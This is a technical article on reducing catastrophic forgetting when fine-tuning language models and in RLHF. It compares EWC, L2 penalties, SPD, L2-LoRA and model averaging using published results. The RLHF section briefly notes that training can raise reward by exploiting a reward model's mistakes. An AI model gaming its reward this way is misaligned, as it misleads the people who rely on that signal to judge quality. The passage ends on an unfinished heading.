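The batch shortcut of squaring the combined gradient affects λ more than accuracy. The definition requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging, but the standard PyTorch calculation returns only the batch's combined gradient, in which opposite gradients cancel. For example, gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 have an average square of 0.01, but the square of their average is 0. Van de Ven found that the shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the shortcut.

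These details help explain why published values of λ for EWC differ so much. Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, settled on 0.00000001 when teaching arithmetic to a small language model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, tried values up to 10¹².

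The largest Fisher values can also limit how large λ can be. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies a weight's displacement by 1 − ηλFᵢ at each step. If ηλFᵢ is greater than 2, the weight overshoots its starting value and ends up farther from it than before, so the swings grow. A few very large values can therefore force λ to be too small to protect the other weights. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) found a long tail of large values in an image network and capped them at 0.001, which allowed a higher λ and better control of forgetting.

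EWC can also reuse the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that EWC with these recycled values did significantly better than a penalty that weights all parameters equally. Reusing them avoids a separate pass over the data but requires the optimizer's state from the earlier training, which developers seldom publish with open models.

### How much data, and which data

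The Fisher diagonal can be estimated from very few examples. In *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Chen and Garner (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a pretrained language model, with LoRA adapters on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated the Fisher on text from the Pile, part of which was in the model's pretraining data. They measured forgetting by perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text from the same source. Without a penalty, fine-tuning raised perplexity from 15.40 to 523.7. With EWC, perplexity after fine-tuning was 18.67 when the Fisher was estimated from 20,000 examples and 18.63 when it was estimated from 20.

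The choice of examples probably matters more than their number. F measures changes in the outputs only on the inputs used to compute it. If a weight matters only for French and the sample contains no French, its Fisher value will be close to zero and EWC will barely penalize changes to it. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the Fisher on a reference distribution that represents the abilities the model should retain.

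Even when F is computed on real pretraining text, the penalty protects skills unevenly, because F is an average over examples. If a weight matters only for a skill that appears in one example out of a thousand, its squared gradient on that example is divided by a thousand. To protect a rare skill, developers would have to make it a larger share of the sample than it was of the pretraining data.

When the pretraining data are unavailable, as they often are, the Fisher can be estimated on a public dataset that exercises the skills to be kept. Šliogeris and colleagues continued training the instruction-tuned Gemma2-2B on Lithuanian web text and estimated the Fisher on MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects. With λ above 10⁶, the model also kept its score on GSM8K, a separate set of school mathematics problems, so the protection extended beyond MMLU. But a strong enough penalty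 preserves every skill by stopping the model from changing, and without a comparison against plain L2, we cannot tell how much the Fisher values contributed. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that using MMLU this way still needs a theoretical justification. A Fisher computed from exam answers does not directly measure which weights matter for skills such as translation or holding a long conversation.

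The other substitute is text generated by the starting model. It requires no outside data, and because each token is sampled from the model's own probabilities, the squared gradients estimate the true Fisher rather than the empirical one. Šliogeris and colleagues mention such samples as a direction for future work. The main weakness would be that the text underrepresents skills the model seldom uses unprompted. An instruction-tuned model generating without prompts may produce mostly chat-like text, so the developer would still need prompts covering the skills to be protected.

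A developer who has the old data can also mix them into the new training. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) trained a small T5 model on Wikipedia passages and then on answering questions about them. EWC, with the Fisher information estimated on the passages, raised scores by 23.4% over ordinary sequential training, while training on both tasks together raised them by 26.8%. EWC is most useful when the old data are too scarce to train on again or repeated training on them would cost too much.

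### Interactions between weights

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats each weight's effect on the outputs as independent of the others. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher value of 100, and the off-diagonal entry linking them is −99. If both rise by 0.1, their effects nearly cancel and the true change in the outputs is 0.01. If one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the change is 1.99. The diagonal gives 1.00 in both cases, so EWC would penalize a harmless change too much and a damaging one too little.

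Kronecker-factored estimates also account for interactions between weights in the same layer. When a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is the product of a and g, the gradient at the layer's output. The layer's Fisher block is then approximately A ⊗ G, where A averages the products of pairs of input values and G does the same for output gradients. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies each entry of A by the whole matrix G. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and G together have about 34 million. The approximation treats inputs and output gradients as independent, and it still ignores interactions between layers.

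In Chen and Garner's experiment with OPT-350M, the Kronecker-factored penalty kept perplexity to 17.24, compared with 18.67 for the diagonal penalty, and its accuracy on MNLI was slightly higher, at 84.21% against 83.67%. With the larger OPT-1.3B, the difference in perplexity was small, at 11.45 against 11.72. The Kronecker-factored estimate also needs more data. With only 20 examples, its perplexity on the smaller model rose to 21.39, worse than the diagonal penalty's 18.63.

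A more compact option stores a single vector v and uses vvᵀ as the Fisher matrix, which captures interactions between weights along one direction. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that this works well for diffusion models, which generate images. One direction may not be enough to summarize a language model's Fisher matrix.

LoRA has its own interaction problem because each entry of its update, the product BA, depends on both factors. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared separate Fisher values for A and B with Fisher values for the whole update. They trained an image model on the classes of CIFAR-100 in stages. Final accuracy was 82.99% without a penalty, 86.41% with separate values and 87.91% with whole-update values. The whole-update method used 6 GB of extra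 memory, compared with 4 GB for separate values, because its Fisher is as large as the weight matrices that LoRA avoids training.

### Small moves and large ones

The quadratic approximation is accurate only near θ₀. In the earlier example, the model answers yes with probability 0.99. If training moves its weight until that probability falls to 0.5, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.10, but the true value is 0.64. The Fisher value correctly reflects that small changes in z around θ₀ hardly affect an almost certain answer, but it doesn't account for the greater effect of a large change.

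EWC is more prone to this error than L2 because it allows large moves wherever the Fisher value is small. The further a weight moves, the less reliable its Fisher value at the starting point becomes as a guide to the move's effect. In the two-weight example, the second weight moved 0.80 under EWC and 0.09 under L2.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their own method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. They trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout, then added random noise to its weights. The network tolerated noise better when they put more of it on weights with low Fisher values than when they spread it evenly, so the Fisher values did carry useful information. But when they confined the noise to weights whose Fisher values implied no effect at all, performance fell just as much as when they had weighted the noise toward low Fisher values. They suggested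 that Bayesian neural networks, which track uncertainty about each weight, might estimate importance better.

### Near-zero values and MAS

A model that is confident and correct on nearly all its old data has very small Fisher values. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, explained this using a classifier's last layer. The gradient for each class's weights is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As the prediction approaches certainty, all these differences approach zero, including the one for the weights that produce the correct answer.

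Memory aware synapses (MAS) avoids the problem by measuring how much each weight changes the length of the network's vector of raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. It needs no labels, and its values don't shrink when the model is confident. Liu and Chang argue that it protects too many weights. A large negative score for a class adds to the vector's length, so the weights that produce it appear important, even though the class's probability would stay close to zero if the score changed slightly. This could matter more for a language model, whose output vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, nearly all irrelevant at any given position.

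Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of every score when computing the Fisher. A confident correct answer then produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake normally would. They tested this by training a network on 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, then adding another 50 in ten steps. Final accuracy was 5.76% with EWC, 13.72% with MAS and 58.94% with reversed scores. When a pretrained vision-language model was trained on four tasks in turn, accuracy on the second task fell from 72.85% to 52.13% under EWC and from 72.77% to 66.51% with reversed scores.

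These gaps may exaggerate the flaw in EWC itself. Liu and Chang computed the Fisher from the dataset's labels, which gives much smaller values for confident answers than the true Fisher does. They also built their image experiments on PyCIL, so their EWC baseline probably used the batch shortcut too. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that EWC had no effect when the Fisher came from a fully trained model. The same shortcut may be the reason, because that paper squares batch gradients, which cancel near a minimum even when the gradients of individual examples are not zero.

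Reversing the scores also removes their link to KL divergence, so they become a heuristic measure of importance rather than an estimate of how much the outputs will change. Whether reversal is useful for large language models is still uncertain. These models have considerable uncertainty when predicting the next token in ordinary text. OPT-350M's perplexity of 15.40, for example, corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens. Near-zero Fisher values are more likely when a developer estimates the Fisher on benchmark questions that the model already answers with confidence.

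### Memory and computation

EWC stores a Fisher value for every trained weight, in addition to the copy of the starting weights that the L2 penalty also needs (14 GB for 7 billion weights). At four bytes each, the Fisher values take another 28 GB, half as much as AdamW's two running averages. They need a format with a wider range than float16 because they are squares of small numbers. For example, a gradient of 0.0001 squares to 0.00000001, which float16 rounds to zero. Using bfloat16, which has a wider range than float16 but less precision, would reduce the 28 GB to 14 GB.

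Estimating the Fisher values takes one forward and one backward pass per example, which is little computation if a few hundred examples are enough.

Kronecker factors need at least twice as much storage as the diagonal and more computation at each training step. The diagonal penalty takes a few multiplications per weight. For a layer whose weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the Kronecker-factored penalty takes about 8,000 multiplications per weight, roughly as much arithmetic as passing 8,000 tokens through that layer.

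## Do the penalties preserve skills in supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow dataset often damages a model's other skills. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) describes large drops in mathematics, coding and instruction following after training on e-commerce or biomedical data. A penalty might prevent this damage without hurting performance on the new task, prevent it only by making the model learn less, or fail to prevent it.

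The early studies used EWC on small models. Thorne and Vlachos (2020) applied it while fine-tuning fact-verification and inference models to remove biases. Sharma and colleagues taught arithmetic to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and Wallat and colleagues used a small T5 model for question answering. In 2025 Šliogeris and colleagues applied EWC to the newer Gemma2-2B, which kept its mathematics score when the penalty was strong enough.

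### EWC in translation training

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison of eleven ways to limit forgetting. They did 95 runs with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuning it on about a million sentence pairs, separately for Amharic, Arabic and Spanish into English. They then used the best settings, slightly adjusted, to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate in both directions between English and either Arabic or Spanish.

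Every run used the instruction-tuned Llama model as the anchor. For EWC, the empirical Fisher was estimated on a sample of the public Tülu 3 instruction data, usually 10,000 examples. The best penalty strength was λ = 100 for Amharic and λ = 1,000 for the other runs.

The first number in each cell below is COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. The second is the average score on eight general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. SPD is Selective Projection Decay, another penalty that pulls the weights toward their starting values.

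| Model and languages | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Amharic to English | 45.6 / 44.9 | 71.5 / 38.6 | 70.9 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 40.5 |
| 1B, Arabic to English | 75.8 / 44.9 | 84.3 / 36.8 | 83.3 / 44.0 | 84.0 / 39.4 |
| 1B, Spanish to English | 81.3 / 44.9 | 86.2 / 37.9 | 85.9 / 44.2 | 86.1 / 40.6 |
| 8B, Arabic and English | 84.4 / 66.8 | 86.7 / 58.5 | 86.6 / 66.1 | 86.6 / 63.2 |
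| 8B, Spanish and English | 86.0 / 66.8 | 87.0 / 55.8 | 87.0 / 65.1 | 86.8 / 60.2 |

With the larger model, EWC preserved most general skills with almost no loss in translation quality. In the Spanish run, it matched plain fine-tuning on COMET, scored slightly lower on BLEU (30.0 against 30.4), and lost 1.7 points on the general tests instead of 11.0. But this model already translated Spanish well, and a million examples raised its COMET score by only 1.0, so there was little learning for even a strong penalty to impede.

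The smaller model had more to learn, and retaining its existing skills meant losing some of the gain from fine-tuning. With EWC, it kept 98% of the COMET gain in Amharic, 94% in Spanish and 88% in Arabic. Amharic had by far the largest gain to make. Its best λ was also ten times weaker, and forgetting under EWC was greatest there, at 2.5 points.

Still, EWC gave a better trade-off than the other methods. When Scholz and colleagues varied λ, they found that for almost every setting of another method, some EWC setting had both a higher COMET score and a higher general average, in all three languages.

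The study did not include plain L2-SP, so we can't separate the effect of the Fisher values from the effect of pulling weights back toward their starting values. The Fisher sample and the general tests also came from the same project, Tülu 3, which may make EWC look more effective than it is. However, the sample contained none of Tülu's synthetic instruction-following examples, and EWC still protected this skill. In the 8B Spanish run, the score on IFEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 78.7 to 72.1 with EWC and to 53.0 without it.

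The experiments also tested Liu and Chang's reversed-score version of EWC, which did not repeat its success on images. In the Arabic run, its best setting reached a general average of 44.1, about the same as EWC's 44.0, but its COMET score was 2.4 points lower. In the Amharic run, its best setting retained no more than plain fine-tuning did.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that finding sensitive directions with Fisher information takes a lot of compute for large language models. They propose preserving the dominant directions of the pretrained weight matrices instead. The diagonal version seems to need a manageable amount of compute at this scale, though. The EWC runs on the 8B model took about 15 hours on two H200 GPUs, while plain fine-tuning took about 17 hours on four of the older A100s.

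### Selective Projection Decay

L2-SP pulls every weight toward its starting value at every step, even when the new task needs the weight to move away. Selective Projection Decay (SPD), which Tian, Huang and Kira introduced in 2024, uses the gradient at each step to check whether the update to each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) is heading toward higher loss. If so, SPD pulls the whole tensor back toward its starting values, with a strength set by λ. Otherwise, it leaves Adam's update unchanged.

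A simplified version of such a check multiplies each weight's gradient by its displacement from the start and sums the products. A positive total means moving further from the start would raise the loss, so a small pull back should help the new task too. Suppose a tensor has two weights, displaced by 0.02 and −0.01. If their gradients are 3 and 1, the total is 0.05 and the pull applies. If the gradients are −3 and 1, the total is −0.07 and there is no pull.

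This check uses the new task's loss, so SPD needs no old data, but it also has no direct information about which weights the old skills depend on.

In the translation study, SPD forgot less than plain fine-tuning in every run but more than EWC. When the 8B model was trained on Spanish, SPD trailed EWC by 4.9 points on the general average. Nearly all of this gap came from DROP, a test that combines reading with arithmetic, on which SPD scored 27.1 and EWC 62.1. On the other seven tests, the starting model averaged 67.6, EWC 65.5, SPD 64.9 and plain fine-tuning 58.6.

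The DROP score may reflect the form of the answers more than reading ability. It differed by tens of points between methods, and it stayed near its original level when 800 general instructions and at most 1,600 specialised translation requests were added to the million translation examples. So little data could hardly preserve reading ability, but it might preserve the way the model answers questions. If so, SPD retained general skills in this run almost as well as EWC, without using any data that represent those skills.

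### Instructions about how to translate

Scholz and colleagues also measured how well the model followed instructions about how to translate, a skill much closer to the new task. The model was told to use a formal or informal tone in one test, to use masculine or feminine forms opposite to those the source sentence suggests in another, and to make the translation shorter or longer than the original in a third. The training examples contained none of these instructions and only told the model to translate the sentence.

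For example, in one test the model had to translate "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" into formal Spanish. The starting model used the formal *usted*, but after fine-tuning, with or without EWC, it used the informal *contigo*.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction in the 8B Spanish run. The tone and gender tests cover translation into Spanish, and the length tests cover both directions.

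| Instruction | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal tone | 86.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 72.0 |
| Masculine or feminine forms | 51.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 38.5 |
| Shorter translation | 80.4 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 58.4 |
| Longer translation | 70.2 | 24.5 | 37.2 | 40.6 |

EWC preserved almost none of this skill. It scored 55.5% on the first test, where a model that ignored the requested tone would score about 50% because half the requests are for each tone. It had partial success with longer translations, but their quality was much lower, with a COMET score of 74.3 under that instruction, compared with 83.7 for plain fine-tuning. The same model had kept nearly all its general skills, so a good benchmark average did not show that it was safe to use for every old task.

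The Fisher sample is a likely cause. Tülu 3 has few examples of this kind, so EWC might have failed to protect the relevant weights. To check, Scholz and colleagues instead estimated the Fisher from 1,600 examples of tone and gender control. The average over the three kinds of instruction was 34.8, compared with 35.3 using Tülu and 32.3 with no penalty, while the general average fell from 65.1 to 58.1.

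They think the cause is the translation training itself. Translation examples hardly push on the weights that general skills such as mathematics depend on, so a modest penalty is enough to keep those weights near their starting values. The weights that control tone are active whenever the model translates, so a million examples push on them. The earlier formula for EWC, h/(h + λF), shows the same effect. With λ = 1 and F = 10, a weight moves 9% of the way to its best value for the new task if that task's curvature h is 1, and 91% if h is 100.

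This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody measured how far the individual weights moved. The check with control examples also doesn't rule out that those examples gave a weaker penalty. All three versions of EWC on the 8B model used λ = 1,000, but different data can produce Fisher values of different overall size, and the analysis compared only normalized values. A larger λ might have preserved more, though it would probably have lowered translation quality somewhat.

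SPD did better here than EWC, averaging 53.3 over the three kinds of instruction. It learned slightly less, with a COMET score of 86.8 instead of 87.0, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. A method that left the hardest tokens out of the loss learned even less, scoring 86.5 on COMET, yet averaged only 32.5 on the instructions. SPD's advantage shrank in the Arabic run, where it averaged 39.7, against 32.7 for EWC and 66.8 for the starting model. Because SPD checks at every step, it may react to the translation gradients in a way that EWC can't with fixed Fisher values, but the study did not isolate this effect.

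Adding the control examples to the training data worked best, with an average of 67.0 in the Spanish run when they were combined with some general instructions. But when the requests in the added examples were worded differently from those in the test, the average fell to 33.7, about the level of plain fine-tuning.

### L2-LoRA

EWC sets a penalty for each weight. A simpler scheme sets one for each layer. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, fine-tune a LoRA adapter with the objective

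L(θ) + η Σ sₗ‖ΔWₗ‖²

where ΔWₗ is the adapter's update to layer l, the product BA. Here η is the overall penalty strength, not the learning rate, and sₗ is the share of the penalty that falls on layer l. Since the penalty applies to the update itself rather than to its two factors, this is L2-SP for an adapter, with the pretrained model as the anchor.

The values sₗ are based on causal tracing. Zhang and colleagues add noise to some of the input tokens, restore one layer's original activations and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In Llama2-7B, the lower layers had the largest effect. Repeating this for each model would take extra computation, so in practice they use a fixed schedule. The lowest third of the layers get a full-strength penalty (sₗ = 1) and the highest third get a small constant. Across the middle third, the penalty falls from one value to the other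 along a cubic curve, with seven eighths of the drop in the first half.

They trained Llama-7B on 170,000 commonsense questions and used MMLU, the set of exam questions, to measure what it retained.

| Model | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge, new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B before training | 29.8 | 41.7 |
| LoRA | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| L2-LoRA | 28.3 | 65.6 |

On these figures, L2-LoRA learned more and forgot less, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and Llama-7B started less than five points above that. An adapter score below chance suggests that the model stopped answering in the expected form, which is different from losing knowledge.

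The LoRA row also comes from another paper. When Zhang and colleagues trained on three tasks in sequence, LoRA scored 25.7 on MMLU after the same commonsense task. Using that score instead halves L2-LoRA's advantage from 5.2 points to 2.6. LoRA and L2-LoRA scored 23.1 and 23.8 after the second task, mathematics, and 23.3 and 23.6 after the third. Two rows of these results list identical subject scores but different averages, so at least one must contain an error. In any case, neither method had any measurable MMLU ability left to retain by the second task.

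The new-task results look better. With Llama2-7B, L2-LoRA scored 65.3 on GSM8K school mathematics, compared with 60.6 for LoRA and 66.5 for full fine-tuning. Over eight commonsense tests it averaged 79.9, compared with 77.6 for LoRA and 79.7 for DoRA, another adapter method. But the commonsense baselines again come from other papers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much general skill these models retained. They also don't give a value for η or compare their schedule with an equal penalty on every layer.

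A side experiment that trained only a few layers on mathematics gives better support for treating layers differently. Training the lowest two layers cut MMLU from 43.95 to 40.37 and left the score on AddSub, a set of arithmetic word problems, at 3.29. Training the highest two cut MMLU by only 0.10 and raised AddSub to 13.42. However, protecting a few of the lowest layers isn't enough when all the others are still trained. In the translation study, EWC's Fisher values were largest in the first six layers and the last one, yet freezing the lowest four in the 8B Spanish run gave a general average of 54.3, slightly below the 55.8 from plain fine-tuning.

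### EWC with adapters over several tasks

Adapters leave the original weights intact, so removing one restores the starting model. An adapter can still damage the model's behaviour while it is active, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, points out. EWC can reduce this damage. In Chen and Garner's experiments with one new task, it prevented nearly all of the adapter's damage to general text prediction, and in Zheng and colleagues' image experiments it helped over a series of tasks.

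Training on a series of tasks can make the penalty unreliable if each finished adapter is merged into the model and a new one is started. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes this problem in its own implementation, which stores Fisher values as a measure of each entry's importance. The new factors A and B have the same names and shapes as the old ones, so the program applies each old value to the new entry in the same row and column. It still computes a penalty, but the result no longer has its original meaning.

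The effect of changing an entry of A depends on B. In the one-number case x = ba, changing a by 0.1 changes x by 0.02 when b = 0.2, but has no effect when b = 0, as it is just after a restart. The penalty computed with the old importance value is the same in both cases. To preserve the original penalty, we would have to convert both the stored reference values and the importance values to the new factors. Zheng and colleagues' method avoids this conversion because it measures importance for the whole update BA.

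### The learning rate and the stopping point

All these results compare a penalty with plain fine-tuning, so they depend on how well the researchers tuned the plain run. Lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier also keeps weights near their starting values, without adding overhead.

For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, a weight covers the fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to its best new value in t steps, where η is again the learning rate. The earlier example matched 17 steps at η = 0.01 with an L2 penalty of λ = 4 for a weight with curvature 4. Weights with lower curvature match closely too:

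| Curvature h | Distance covered with L2, λ = 4 | Distance covered in 17 plain steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Halving the learning rate has almost the same effect as halving the number of steps, so L2-SP offers little beyond early stopping in this simple case. EWC can do more because it also uses information about the old skills. The calculation is different with Adam, but the penalties still need to be compared with a tuned baseline.

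Scholz and colleagues report a single learning rate for full fine-tuning, 0.000001, and one pass through the data. Both are at the low end of the ranges recommended in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which are 0.000001 to 0.000005 and one to three passes. The guide also warns that larger rates speed up forgetting, so the plain runs already used gentle settings. But Scholz and colleagues searched over settings for EWC, and there is no sign that they did the same for the learning rate or stopping point in plain fine-tuning.

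A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the Arabic run with the 1B model, EWC achieved 88% of the full COMET gain and lost 0.9 points on the general tests, while plain fine-tuning lost 8.1. If translation loss and forgetting both follow quadratic curves along the path of training, a plain run would reach 88% of the gain after covering 66% of the distance, with 43% of the forgetting, or 3.5 points. EWC would still be ahead, but by 2.6 points instead of 7.2. Saving and testing a few checkpoints during the plain run would allow this gap to be measured directly.

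The baseline for L2-LoRA is even weaker, because some of the LoRA scores it is compared with come from other papers. Differences in learning rate, stopping point or scoring method could account for part of L2-LoRA's lead.

Other optimizer settings also matter. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting that occurs when the training data changes subject to the output weights of tokens that rarely or never appear in the new data. Each training step lowers these tokens' scores very slightly. Adam rescales gradients, so even tiny ones can produce full-sized steps if they keep pointing the same way.

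A small constant in Adam's denominator, ε, limits this effect. If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷, Adam moves the weight at each step by 0.91 times the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸, and by 0.01 times the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁵. Raising ε only for the affected output weights removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, without reducing learning on the new task.

An L2 penalty toward the starting weights would resist the same drift. Under Adam, part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from correcting a side effect of the optimizer. Changing one setting can also correct it, without storing a second copy of the weights.

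## How much reward do the penalties cost in RLHF?

In RLHF the goal is a reward to maximize instead of a loss to minimize, so the penalty carries a minus sign:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers that the current model generates to them. The starting weights θ₀ are those of the instruction-tuned model. If the reward model's scores were all ten times larger, λ would have to be ten times larger to give the same result.

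The one-weight case gives a rough idea of how much reward is lost to a penalty. In the invented example from earlier, the model starts with a reward of 4 and a benchmark average of 58. We assume that plain training takes these to 6 and 52, that the reward curves down on either side of its peak with curvature h, and that the benchmark average falls with the square of the distance from θ₀.

| Penalty strength | Distance covered | Reward | Benchmark average |
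|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 6.00 | 52.0 |
| λ = h/3 | 0.75 | 5.88 | 54.6 |
| λ = h | 0.50 | 5.50 | 56.5 |
| λ = 3h | 0.25 | 4.88 | 57.6 |

With a mild penalty of λ = h/3, the model keeps 94% of the reward gain and still avoids 44% of the forgetting. Averaging with α = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 would give the same three rows, because with a single weight both methods give a value between the old one and the new one. If averaging does better in practice, the reason must be something this simple case leaves out.

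### The OpenLLaMA experiments

Lin and colleagues released the first comparison of the two remedies in RLHF in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B because it takes little compute to train and because its pretraining data are public, which let them also test replay. They first tuned the model on ShareGPT, then used rejection sampling fine-tuning with prompts from HH-RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless. They ran ten rounds of sampling and training, each with 32 answers per prompt for 2,048 prompts.

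They tracked three groups of skills: common sense (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and French to English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Common sense scores improved at first and declined later, so a short run could beat the starting model on both reward and common sense.

They then tried to reduce the losses in several ways.

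| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | The model after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty toward θ₀ | λ = 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 1 |
| L2 penalty toward θ₀ | λ = 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.1 |
| LoRA | Several ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Strength 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 |
| Model averaging | α from 0 to 1 |

Distillation here penalizes the squared difference between the current model's output probabilities and the starting model's. The experiments also included a moving average of the weights.

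All these methods reduced the alignment tax, but all of them also lowered reward. On the graphs of reward against benchmark scores, the curve for model averaging lay above nearly all the others, so for the same amount of retention, the L1 and L2 penalties generally lowered reward more than averaging did. Lin and colleagues present these results as plots and include no scores for the penalty runs in their tables, which makes the size of the difference harder to determine.

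In the LoRA runs, limiting which layers could change also reduced reward. The model needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward when only the feed-forward layers had adapters, but rank 16 was enough when the attention layers had them too.

Lin and colleagues scored these runs with their own reward model. Training can raise this score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so some of the reward lost under a penalty may not be a real loss of quality, and the graphs don't show how much.

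### Replay and the KL penalty

To test replay, Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the alignment data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the alignment data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation.

Their explanation is that the replayed text may have contained too little of what some skills need, because it was a tiny sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. They put the sample at about 0.01% of the pretraining data in one place and 0.03% in another, while the token counts in their implementation notes imply 0.13%. OpenAI had recovered most of InstructGPT's losses with the same kind of fix, so how well replay works may depend a good deal on how much text the developer uses and how they choose it.

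Larger coefficients on PPO's usual KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between forgetting and reward. The comparison used coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

PPO's instability limits this comparison. With KL coefficients below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, typically by suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. The KL curve therefore has only three points and doesn't cover weaker penalties. Every PPO run included some KL penalty, so the comparison was between strengthening that penalty and averaging weights after a run with a weaker one, two methods that a developer can combine.

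### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26). They averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in one part at a time and kept the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the input part improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They found the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

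The gain in reward is surprising because RLHF had changed those layers to raise the reward, and partly undoing the change raised it further. The proposed explanation is that the old and new tasks share low-level features, but this needs separate examination.

This led them to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each part k of the network its own mixing ratio:

αₖθ⁽ᵏ⁾ + (1 − αₖ)θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾

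The ratios must average a chosen α. With α = 0.4 and three parts, for example, they might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

Finding the ratios that maximize reward would be another reinforcement learning problem, so they instead generated answers with the RLHF model, drew about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest reward, and searched for the ratios that made the averaged model most likely to produce those answers. The search adjusts only a few numbers and needs no examples of the old skills.

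HMA's trade-off curve lay above that of plain averaging for all three training methods. Dividing the network into six or nine parts instead of three gave slightly less improvement. With more ratios to adjust, the search overfit the reward, which rose further while reading comprehension fell. AdaMerging, an earlier method that can set a separate ratio for every layer, had a similar problem. Optimizing its 26 ratios on labelled reading comprehension data produced a merged model that did poorly on common sense.

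The HMA formula printed in the implementation notes makes the ratios add up to α instead of averaging α, so anyone reimplementing the method should check it. With three parts and α = 0.3, the mean ratio would be 0.1 instead of 0.3. This would change where each model falls along the curve, but comparisons between whole curves would still be valid.

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA with α = 0.2 to two released models. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is an aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own.

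| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, so averaging did not reduce these models' measured alignment. But AlpacaEval 2.0 has only 805 prompts, so the win-rate gains amount to about ten prompts for the Mistral model and two for the Gemma model. The reading comprehension gains of 1.3 to 1.5 points are more convincing.

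These figures don't include the instruction-tuned models that the Zephyr models started from, so they don't show how much of the alignment tax HMA recovered. They also leave out plain averaging, although HMA scored above it in a separate plot for Zephyr-7B-β that used an open preference model called PairRM. Lin and colleagues did not test L1 or L2 penalties on either model.

### The recommended mixing ratio

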